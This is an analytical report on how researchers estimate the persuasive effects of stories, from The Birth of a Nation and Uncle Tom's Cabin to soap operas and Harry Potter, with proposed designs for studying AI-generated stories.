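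If distributors send the film first to towns where interest in donation is already rising, the estimate of its effect will be too high. To avoid this, researchers look for what economists call an instrument, something that affected exposure but had no other connection with attitudes. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is hard to study this way because nobody has a comparable record of places that the book reached late or not at all.

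### *The Birth of a Nation* on tour

D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) presents the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescue white Southerners from Black men after the Civil War. About 10 million Americans saw it in its first two years. Ang (2023) used the film's slow five-year tour to estimate its effects on racial violence, Klan membership and present-day hate crime.

The film ran for three hours and needed special projection equipment and an orchestra, so companies of 50 to 100 people took it from town to town. Research assistants found 6,266 newspaper advertisements for screenings. These advertisements and reports from a trade magazine showed that the film had reached 621 of about 3,100 US counties by the end of 1919. It played in every state except Kansas, where the governor had banned it. Ang argues that demand was high everywhere, so the route depended mostly on town size, distance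 and the available theatres.

Ang then compared the weeks before and after the film arrived in each county. He knew the exact dates of the screenings and the attacks, and could compare each county with others in the same state, as he explains in EconoFact's *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023). In the five weeks from the film's arrival, the weekly chance of a lynching rose by 0.0011, compared with an average of 0.0003. The weekly chance of a race riot rose by 0.00034, compared with an average of 0.00009. Ang describes both as fourfold increases.

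Those increases come from very few events. Across 621 counties and five weeks, the extra lynchings come to about

0.0011 × 621 × 5 = 3.4

and the same calculation for riots gives about one. By the usual test, neither increase is statistically significant (p = 0.06 for lynchings and 0.30 for riots). Ang also gave counties random false arrival dates 500 times. Only two of the 500 produced a larger increase in lynchings than the real dates did, but 7.4 percent produced a larger increase in riots. The evidence on lynchings is therefore fairly good and the evidence on riots is weak.

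Two other checks support the result on lynchings. *Mickey*, a comedy that toured from 1918 and sold more tickets, was not followed by a similar rise in violence. In states where *The Birth of a Nation* played more widely, murders of minorities increased over the following decade, but murders of white people did not.

### From theatres to Klan chapters

The Klan did not exist when the film came out. A preacher named William Simmons revived it in November 1915 and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes in Atlanta. Ang couldn't compare Klan chapters before and after the film because there were none before, so he used the theatres that counties already had in 1914 as an instrument for where the film was shown. Fewer than 60 percent of counties had a theatre, and those without one could rarely show the film.

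After adjusting for population, literacy, earlier lynchings and many other differences, he found that counties with a theatre in 1914 were 21.9 percentage points more likely to show the film. They were also 14.5 points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. If theatres affected the Klan only through this film, the effect of showing it was

0.145 / 0.219 = 0.66

or 66 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 39 to 93. This is the same calculation as for a trial that encourages people to watch a serial, with the theatre in place of the encouragement.

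The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that theatres mattered only through this film. A town with a theatre might also have had better meeting halls or more shopkeepers to recruit. If such advantages alone made a Klan chapter 5 points more likely, the effect of the film would be

(0.145 − 0.05) / 0.219 = 0.43

so a fairly small error in the assumption would remove a third of the effect.

Kansas provides a useful comparison, because its theatres couldn't show the film during the tour. Kansas counties with a theatre in 1914 were 13.8 percentage points less likely to have a Klan chapter than those without one, which suggests that theatres alone didn't attract the Klan. But Kansas has only 105 counties, and the confidence interval runs from about −36 to 8 points. If theatres themselves raised the likelihood of a chapter by 8 points, the film's effect would fall to about 30 points. Ang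 also found that counties whose first theatre opened after 1918, when the tour was nearly over, were no more likely to have a chapter than counties with no theatre.

A simpler comparison of counties that did and didn't show the film, with the same adjustments, gives an effect of only 11 points. Ang offers two plausible reasons for the large gap. Some screenings left no surviving advertisement, so the comparison group includes counties that did show the film. Distributors also preferred wealthy city audiences, while the Klan recruited mostly lower-middle-class men from medium-sized towns. He suggests that the true effect may lie between the two estimates, a wide range that runs from a modest influence to one that made a Klan chapter almost certain.

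Ang applied the same method to data from this century. Showing the film in 1915–19 raised the number of hate crimes in 2000–2018 by an estimated 1.2 per 100,000 people a year (interval 0.2 to 2.1), nearly doubling the average of 1.4. Showing it also made a county 37 percentage points more likely to have had an active hate group. The simpler comparison gives effects of only 0.2 hate crimes and 12 percentage points.

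Very few people who had seen the film on tour were still alive by then, so their memory of it can't explain these effects. Ang suggests that the film helped to create Klan chapters, which passed their members and rituals to later groups. He attributes nearly all of the modern effect to the earlier chapters, although his analysis relies on strong assumptions. If a story leads people to found an organisation, its influence could therefore outlast its effect on any individual reader.

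### The dispute over Ang's results

The economist Robert Kaestner rejects all three sets of results. His paper *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023) reviews historical research on the Klan and re-examines Ang's evidence on violence, Klan chapters and modern hate. He calls Ang's analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and its claims misleading.

Only 15 of the counties that showed the film had a lynching or race riot in the following year, so a few errors in the dates could considerably change the results on violence.

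Kaestner argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise in 1919–24 and its collapse in 1925–27. Some facts that Ang reports fit this objection. The data contain only five Klan chapters from before the end of 1919 but 1,047 by 1925, and membership took off after the Klan set up a recruiting department in June 1920. However, a national recruiting drive explains when the Klan grew better than it explains where. Recruiters might have had more success in towns where audiences had cheered the film, but if they simply preferred towns with theatres, Ang's method would wrongly attribute the recruiters' results to the film.

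The claims about present-day hate crimes are the hardest to defend. They extend the same assumption about theatres by another 80 years, requiring that nothing else connected with having a theatre in 1914 affected hate crime after 2000. Ang found little relationship between theatres and later population changes, which rules out one of many alternative explanations.

Kaestner finished the critique too late for Econ Journal Watch (2023) to invite Ang to reply in the same issue, so the journal offered Ang space in a later one. The September issue of Econ Journal Watch (2024) contains another article by Kaestner but no reply from Ang.

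Some of the film's influence is clear without statistics. The original Klan did not burn crosses or wear uniform white robes. The film showed both, and the new Klan adopted them.

### The same film as a story of reconciliation

*The Birth of a Nation* also promoted unity, though only among white people. It popularised the Lost Cause, a retelling of the Civil War that denies the South fought to preserve slavery. The film shows white Northerners and Southerners becoming allies against Black Americans, whom it presents as a common threat.

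Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, tested whether this message reached the public. They analysed more than 25 million newspaper pages from over 1,000 counties and found that, after screenings, local papers used more patriotic and less divisive language. More men joined the navy, and parents in former Confederate and Unionist states more often chose first names associated with the other side. These changes occurred in both North and South, along with more white supremacist language and more discrimination against Black workers.

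Esposito and colleagues used another film as their instrument: *The Million Dollar Mystery*, an adventure about missing money that came out 231 days before *The Birth of a Nation*. It had no obvious political message but played in many of the same places, so it helped to predict where *The Birth of a Nation* would go. A lively film market could also have affected local opinion in other ways. To check this, they looked at places that had shown only the adventure film and at the period before *The Birth of a Nation* came out. The adventure film had no effect in either case.

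The two studies are not fully independent. The teams began separately but later shared their records of screenings, which agree for 83 percent of the counties in both samples. Still, they used different instruments and outcomes. A researcher measuring only national unity might have judged the film a success, while one counting only lynchings would have missed how it brought former enemies together. Esposito and colleagues also can't separate the effects of the film's ideas, so they can't say whether a story about reconciliation without the racism would have had the same effect.

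### Soap operas and family size

The Brazilian study mentioned at the start of the report, *Soap Operas and Fertility* by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), used television coverage in place of a touring schedule. The researchers compared births in areas that received Globo, Brazil's main producer of soap operas, with births in areas that did not, adjusting for differences between places and years.

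The estimated effect of about 7 percent amounts to 0.2 children per woman at the 1991 fertility rate, or 0.4 at the 1970 rate. The estimate is valid only if, without Globo, fertility would have changed at the same rate in areas that got the signal early as in areas that got it late. It would be too high if Globo had expanded first into towns where women were already getting better jobs and having fewer children.

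The signal also brought news, advertisements and other programmes, but parents named children after the soap operas' characters, which suggests that the soap operas themselves mattered. Similarly, Ang found that more white boys in the United States were called Benjamin, the name of the film's hero, in the decade after its release. A name shows that a character made an impression on the parents, but not what they thought about family size or race.

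### What behaviour reveals about attitudes

All three studies rely mainly on behaviour or published text. This avoids demand effects, because the people studied were not responding to a researcher. But behaviour can be weak evidence of attitudes.

Lynchings are the clearest example, because a few dozen men can carry one out while average opinion in their county stays the same. The violence after screenings occurred mostly in counties with larger Black populations and a history of racial violence. Ang takes this as a sign that the film helped existing racists act together. Extreme acts could therefore increase without anyone becoming more prejudiced, much as the AI conversations described earlier increased petition signing mainly among people who already agreed.

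No detailed surveys of racial attitudes exist from the time. Ang found no effect on how counties voted, though votes are a crude measure of prejudice and only about 15 million people out of 95 million voted in 1912. In a 1946 poll, people in states where the film had played more widely were less keen to ban the Klan. In surveys from the 1970s, people in counties that had shown the film rated Black Americans less favourably. The share with extremely negative views was larger, while the share with positive views was about the same. By then, the Klan could have been shaping local opinion for decades, so these surveys can't show that attitudes changed first.

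The Payne Fund's 1931 study of white schoolchildren, which Ang describes as one of the earliest social science experiments on media, provides more direct evidence. The children responded to 24 statements that measured their attitudes, which county records cannot do. The study found that they were more prejudiced after seeing the film and remained so.

Changes in newspaper language and births can also have several explanations. An editor may print more patriotic articles because readers want them or because his own views have changed. A woman may have fewer children because she now prefers a small family, or because her husband does. To learn which attitudes changed, researchers would need repeated surveys in the same places, starting before the story reaches them.

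### AI-generated stories

AI-generated stories have no common text, touring schedule or newspaper advertisements. Ang told the Harvard Kennedy School that even ordinary modern media are hard to study, because people have so much choice that it's difficult to tell whether media change their views or reflect them, and because hardly anyone misses the biggest events. When people can order a story to suit their taste, it's even harder to tell whether the story changed their views.

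Product launches could partly replace the touring schedule. Suppose an app that writes personal stories launches in Denmark in January and in Norway in July. Researchers could use existing opinion surveys to see whether attitudes in the two countries diverge between those months, without any help from the company. But with only two countries, an election in either could ruin the comparison, and the company may have launched first where it expected the most enthusiasm. Norwegians also have the app after July, so the comparison can't detect an effect that takes a year to build up. Finally, it measures only the average effect of all the app's stories. If half of them favour organ donation and half make it look dangerous, that average could be zero even though every story persuades its reader.

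A stronger design is for the company to withhold the feature from a random group of users. Technology companies often do this to test whether a feature increases use, and would only have to add attitude questions. Say an app with 20 million users withholds its story feature from 1 percent of them, and a tenth of those 200,000 people answer a survey. With 20,000 answers from each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the smallest effect that researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is

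√(15.68 × 25² / 20,000) = 0.7 points

If only 5 percent of the other users ever read a story, the effect on those readers would have to be 0.7/0.05 = 14 points to be detectable. A baseline survey that correlates at 0.8 with the later one lowers this to 8.4 points, which is still large for a lasting effect.

Withholding the feature from whole towns would reduce contact between the two groups, as in the village trials, but it wouldn't stop people from using a rival app. The company controls who gets the feature, so outside researchers need its agreement before the launch.

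Usage logs linked to surveys would show who read which stories and how many. Simply comparing heavy and light readers would have the same weakness as cultivation research, because people who already support donation may ask for stories that praise it. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the randomness in language models, which usually choose their words partly by chance. Two users who type the same request can therefore get different stories. In one, the kidney patient recovers and thanks the donor's family, and in the other she dies on the waiting list. If the request, the model version and all the information the model has about the two users are the same, then which ending each user got was random. Researchers could compare the later attitudes of thousands of such users. They would have to group people by the first version each received, because someone who dislikes an ending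 may ask for another.

An archive of generated stories could show how often stories favour one side, how much they resemble one another, and whether this changed when the company that runs the model updated it. It can't show any effect on readers unless researchers also know who read what. Outsiders can build a rough archive by sending the same requests to a model every month, but they would miss anything the model adds based on a user's history. Only the company has the stories that people received, and it may delete them before anyone thinks of studying their ten-year effect.

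The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. The law defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, so a site where people publish AI-written stories fits the definition better than a private chat does. The right to request data doesn't oblige a company to withhold a feature from anyone or to survey its users.

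Researchers can also ask readers for their story histories. People in the EU are entitled to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and survey participants could share their histories with the names removed. Those who agree will probably be more trusting than average, so this works best inside a randomised study in which everyone has agreed to share before being assigned to a group. Donated histories would still miss stories that people generate on their own computers with freely downloadable models, because no company logs those.

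## What is known about the influence of famous novels

The best-known stories that supposedly changed a country's attitudes are novels. The evidence for their influence is weaker than for that of *The Birth of a Nation*, because nobody recorded when a novel reached each town. The usual example is *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Its hero is an enslaved man whose owner sells him away from his wife and children, and whose last owner has him whipped to death. In a second plot, a young couple flee to Canada with their son.

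Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in protest against the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required people in the free states to help return escaped slaves. An antislavery newspaper, the *National Era*, printed it in 41 weekly instalments from June 1851 to April 1852, and John P. Jewett of Boston published it as a book in March 1852. Winship (2007), in *Uncle Tom's Cabin: History of the Book in the 19th-Century United States*, puts Jewett's total at about 310,000 copies by late spring 1853. The Essential Civil War Curriculum, an online reference work, gives British sales of about 1.5 million within a year.

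Theatres soon staged Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Southern writers responded with at least 29 novels before the Civil War, many of which portrayed enslaved people as better off than free Black people in the North. Most Southern states discouraged sales of Stowe's book, and a Maryland court sentenced Samuel Green, a free Black minister, to ten years in prison for owning a copy.

### Sales, reviews, speeches and votes

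In *Harriett Beecher Stowe and Uncle Tom's Cabin*, an essay adapted partly from his book *Mightier than the Sword*, Reynolds (2026) argues that no other book in American history did more to shape public opinion than Stowe's novel. He says it strengthened the Northern feeling behind Abraham Lincoln and the new Republican Party and provoked a proslavery reaction in the South, both of which helped bring on the war. He thinks critics who call its political effect negligible overlook how much power public opinion had over the government. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks opinion didn't matter, but it doesn't show that the novel changed opinion.

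Sales of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* show how many people it could have affected. A magazine guessed in 1852 that every copy had ten readers. If so, 310,000 copies reached 3.1 million people, equal to about 23 percent of the population of the free states. Suppose a fifth of Northern voters read the book and it permanently raised their opposition to slavery by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Average opposition among all Northern voters would rise by only 2 points. But if voters were evenly divided beforehand, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the antislavery share would rise from 50 to about 53 percent, which could decide a close election. The sales figures are compatible with that effect, a much larger one, or none.

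The novel's sales in Britain suggest that sales are a poor measure of persuasion. Britain had abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, so many British buyers presumably already agreed with the novel.

American sales also ended early. Winship found that demand stopped unexpectedly in spring 1853 and that nobody printed more copies for years, except perhaps a few in 1859. The next certain printing was of 270 copies in November 1862. If the novel influenced the elections of 1856 and 1860, it did so mainly through old copies, what readers remembered or had told others, or the stage versions.

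The plays based on *Uncle Tom's Cabin* reached a rougher and poorer audience than the book. In September 1854, a South Carolina planter complained that slaveholders could no longer recapture people who had escaped, now that "Uncle Tom" was popular in the theatres. *Stories of the South* (Prince, 2014) describes how the plays went from attacking slavery to being closer to minstrel shows, comic entertainment in which white actors caricatured Black people. Attendance figures would therefore combine people who saw plays with the same title but opposite messages.

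Letters and reviews describe reactions in more detail, but only those of people who wrote them down. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass wrote that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had won over huge numbers of people who had not cared about slavery before. He was well placed to notice this, but he also had every reason to hope for it. William Lloyd Garrison cried over the book, but he had been publishing an abolitionist newspaper since 1831. Macmillan's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, from a history textbook, calls a novel's effect on opinion impossible to measure precisely, yet concludes that this one "clearly helped to crystallize" Northern feeling. Researchers can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but the reactions of readers who already agreed with the novel establish neither. Diaries that record the same person's views before and after reading would be better evidence, if researchers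 chose the diaries without knowing what they contained about the novel.

Political speeches are similarly weak evidence of a novel's influence. The Ohio congressman Joshua Giddings told the House of Representatives that Stowe had done more for freedom in a year than any politician, but he had already opposed slavery in Congress for more than a decade. Vollaro (2009), in *Lincoln, Stowe, and the “Little Woman/Great War” Story*, points out that few political leaders commented on the novel in the eight years before the war. This doesn't show that the novel had no effect, since politicians may avoid subjects that could lose them votes.

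Votes come closest to measuring opinion across the whole North, although women, who made up much of the novel's readership, couldn't cast them. These are the national vote shares of the main antislavery party in each presidential election:

| Year | Party | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1848 | Free Soil | 10.1% |
| 1852 | Free Soil | 4.9% |
| 1856 | Republican | 33.1% |
| 1860 | Republican | 39.8% |

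The antislavery Free Soil Party's share of the presidential vote halved between 1848 and November 1852, when *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had been out for eight months and was selling fast. This doesn't prove the novel failed to persuade readers, because the party's 1848 candidate, former president Martin Van Buren, had a large personal following. But the antislavery vote rose sharply only after the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, which allowed settlers in new territories to vote for slavery. The Republican Party formed in opposition to that law.

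### Rival causes

The Fugitive Slave Act is the most difficult rival explanation because it both moved Stowe to write the novel and angered other Northerners. If the law made people both more hostile to slavery and more eager to read about it, readers would be more antislavery than non-readers even if the novel persuaded nobody. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Harriet Beecher Stowe and Uncle Tom's Cabin* describes a crowd of 50,000 who gathered in Boston in 1854 to oppose the capture of Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery. They may have read Stowe, but seeing Burns in chains could also have angered them.

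More political shocks followed the publication of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Settlers in Kansas fought over slavery, a Southern congressman beat the antislavery senator Charles Sumner unconscious in 1856, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that Black people could not be citizens. John Brown raided a federal arsenal in 1859, hoping to start a slave uprising. Brooke argues in *There Is a North* that popular culture transformed Northern politics, and according to his publisher's summary, the novel did more to establish the Republican Party than the attack on Sumner did. Comparing the two requires an estimate of each one's effect, and it is unclear how anyone would get one.

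Even perfect data might not show how much of the change was due to *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, because the novel's effect may have depended on other events. Suppose the antislavery vote would have been 10 percent without either the novel or the Kansas-Nebraska Act, 12 percent with only the novel, 25 percent with only the Act and 35 percent with both. The novel then adds 2 points without the Act and 10 points with it. Such an interaction is quite plausible, since people who had cried over the novel may have reacted more strongly to the news from Kansas.

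Political scientists found in 2022 that party loyalty predicted enlistment in the Union army better than earlier support for Black suffrage or the Free Soil Party did, and that Republican newspapers played down slavery when trying to mobilise people for the war. These findings count against the idea that most Northerners went to war out of sympathy for enslaved people. However, they don't rule out an indirect effect, in which the novel made people Republicans and party loyalty then led them to enlist.

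Vollaro stresses Northern hostility to abolitionists. Mobs attacked them 11 times between 1842 and 1848 (fewer than two attacks a year) and another 11 times between the start of 1859 and the outbreak of war (almost five a year). In 1863, rioters in New York killed dozens of Black people and abolitionists. But riots are as poor a guide to average opinion as lynchings, and attacks on abolitionists might have increased because their cause was gaining support. Vollaro also cites the scholar Thomas Gossett's finding that Southerners began to ignore the novel after about two years. If so, anger about the book can't have contributed much directly to secession in 1860.

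No one seems to have tested quantitatively how *Uncle Tom's Cabin* affected Northern opinion. If newspaper advertisements show when the stage versions reached each town, researchers could estimate the effect by applying difference-in-differences to the votes of 1852 and 1856, which would remove any effect that the Kansas-Nebraska Act had on all counties alike. Economists have already used matched towns to estimate how refugees from the German revolutions of 1848 affected enlistment in the Union army.

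### Lincoln's remark

The best-known evidence for the influence of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is a remark that Lincoln probably never made. When he met Harriet Beecher Stowe at the White House in December 1862, he supposedly greeted her as the little woman whose book had started the war. Vollaro traced the story to an 1896 article that reported it second-hand. Neither Lincoln nor Stowe left any record of the remark.

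The usual wording comes from a 1911 biography by Stowe's son Charles and grandson Lyman. Charles was 12 at the time of the meeting and may not have been there. He had also left the remark out of his earlier biography of his mother. Isabella Beecher Hooker, a relative who did attend, wrote that Lincoln had no idea who Stowe was. Even if Lincoln made the remark, it would show only what one politician believed, or thought it polite to say to a famous guest.

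### *The Jungle* and *Looking Backward*

Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to win readers over to socialism and to the cause of immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Readers were more upset by the passages about contaminated meat than by the hero's loss of his job, home, wife and son. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had described. About four months after the book appeared, Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act, neither of which improved working conditions.

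There is stronger evidence that *The Jungle* influenced the Meat Inspection Act than that it influenced the Pure Food and Drug Act. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist, had campaigned against adulterated food for years, and the Senate passed its food and drug bill a few days before the novel came out as a book. A socialist newspaper had serialised it in 1905, but to a much smaller public. The case also shows how easily researchers could measure the wrong outcome. A questionnaire about wages and unions, the subjects Sinclair cared about, might have shown little change among readers who had stopped buying sausages.

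Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) led readers to organise politically. In the novel, a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the state runs all industry and everyone has an equal income. By the end of 1888, admirers had founded a Nationalist Club in Boston to promote Bellamy's plan to nationalise industry, and within a few years there were more than 150 clubs across the country. Most had closed by the mid-1890s, and many of their members had moved to the Populist Party.

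The clubs are better evidence of Bellamy's influence than sales figures are, because founding a club takes effort and these clubs took their programme from his novel. But they don't show how many people the novel persuaded, because many members may already have favoured public ownership. For those members, the novel would have provided a shared plan and a reason to meet.

### The novels that people forget

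Lists of influential novels leave out the persuasive novels that were followed by no change at all. Suppose authors publish 1,000 novels that each call for some reform, and 20 of those reforms happen within ten years, all for reasons unrelated to the novels. People later remember those 20 novels as prophetic, along with 5 others that they simply enjoy:

| | Reform followed | No reform followed | Share followed by reform |
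|---|---|---|---|
| All the novels | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Novels that people remember | 20 | 5 | 80% |

Anyone who studied only the remembered novels would conclude that political fiction usually works, although in this example it never does.

By a rough count, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and the 29 or more Southern replies to it make at least 30 novels about slavery from the 1850s, and only Stowe's is famous for changing opinion. According to the Bill of Rights Institute, many Northern writers also imitated Stowe with less success, so the true proportion that became famous for this is even lower. At least one publisher failed to predict the novel's success. The first Boston firm that Stowe's sister approached turned it down, expecting it to fail and to damage the firm's business with the South.

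A fairer study would choose its novels before looking at what happened after they were published, for example by taking every political novel that one trade journal advertised in 1852. It would also need a measure of public opinion from before publication, because novels may sell best when the public is already coming to agree with them.

### Testing Harry Potter

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying living readers. In *The greatest magic of Harry Potter*, Vezzali, Stathi and colleagues (2015) tested whether reading J. K. Rowling's series about a young wizard reduces prejudice. The hero befriends wizards whose parents have no magic, whom the villains despise.

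The first of the three studies was an experiment with 34 Italian schoolchildren, aged about ten, who answered questions about immigrants and then took a six-week course on the Harry Potter books. One group read and discussed passages about prejudice, such as a scene in which a bully insults Harry's friend Hermione for having non-magical parents. The other group read unrelated passages, such as the one in which Harry buys his first wand. A week later, according to Fortune (2017), the children answered the same questions again. Attitudes toward immigrants had improved in the group that read about prejudice, but only among children who identified with Harry.

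The experiment tested selected Harry Potter passages together with a classroom discussion, which Nature World News' *Potterheads Rejoice* (2016) describes as being about prejudice. That discussion could have produced the whole effect. Both groups also read Harry Potter, so the experiment can't show how the whole series affects a child who reads it alone.

The sample is very small too. With 17 children in each group, a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the two questionnaires, the smallest effect that the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is

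√(15.68 × 25² × (1 − 0.8²) / 17) = 14 points

If only half the children identified with Harry, the effect among them would have to be about 20 points for the experiment to detect it. An experiment that can detect only such large effects will tend to overestimate any effect it finds. The researchers also couldn't assign identification at random, and children who identified with Harry may have been more open to the lesson for other reasons.

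The other two studies surveyed people only once. Among 117 Italian high-school students, those who had read more of the books and identified with Harry had more favourable attitudes towards gay people. Among university students who did not identify with the villain, Voldemort, those with greater exposure to the series had better attitudes towards refugees. Relkov (2014) describes this as exposure to the films, in which case it isn't evidence about reading. As in cultivation research, the cause could run the other way, since tolerant teenagers may read more of the series because they enjoy stories about tolerance more.

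According to another version of the abstract, from co-author Elena Trifiletti, the link also depended on how recently people had read the books. This could mean the books' influence fades, but people who reread a series as they grow up probably differ in other ways from those who gave it up at eleven. None of the three studies measured the same readers months after they finished a book.

A new bestseller would be easier to test than a novel nearly everybody knows. Public libraries often have long waiting lists for popular novels, and a library could randomly decide who gets a copy first. Researchers would survey everyone before the first loans and again several months later, while half of them were still waiting. The comparison would end when the second group got the book, so a year-long comparison would require the library to keep them waiting for a year.

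### Mechanisms and time scales

These cases suggest how a story might have lasting political effects, though they can't provide an effect size or a persistence ratio for any novel. *The Jungle* gave a president a reason to investigate, and a law followed within months. *Looking Backward* brought sympathisers together in clubs that lasted a few years. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had almost stopped selling after 14 months, but people were still staging it half a century later.

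*Uncle Tom's Cabin* also provoked opponents for decades. The Southern writer Thomas Dixon saw a stage version in 1901 and was so angry that he wrote racist novels in reply. One of them, *The Clansman*, became the film *The Birth of a Nation*.

In each case, a few unusually motivated people were responsible for much of the novel's influence, and the average reader's attitude may hardly have changed. An experiment with a few hundred readers would probably include nobody like Dixon. Researchers who follow readers for years should therefore also ask them whether the story led them to join a group, write something or try to persuade others.
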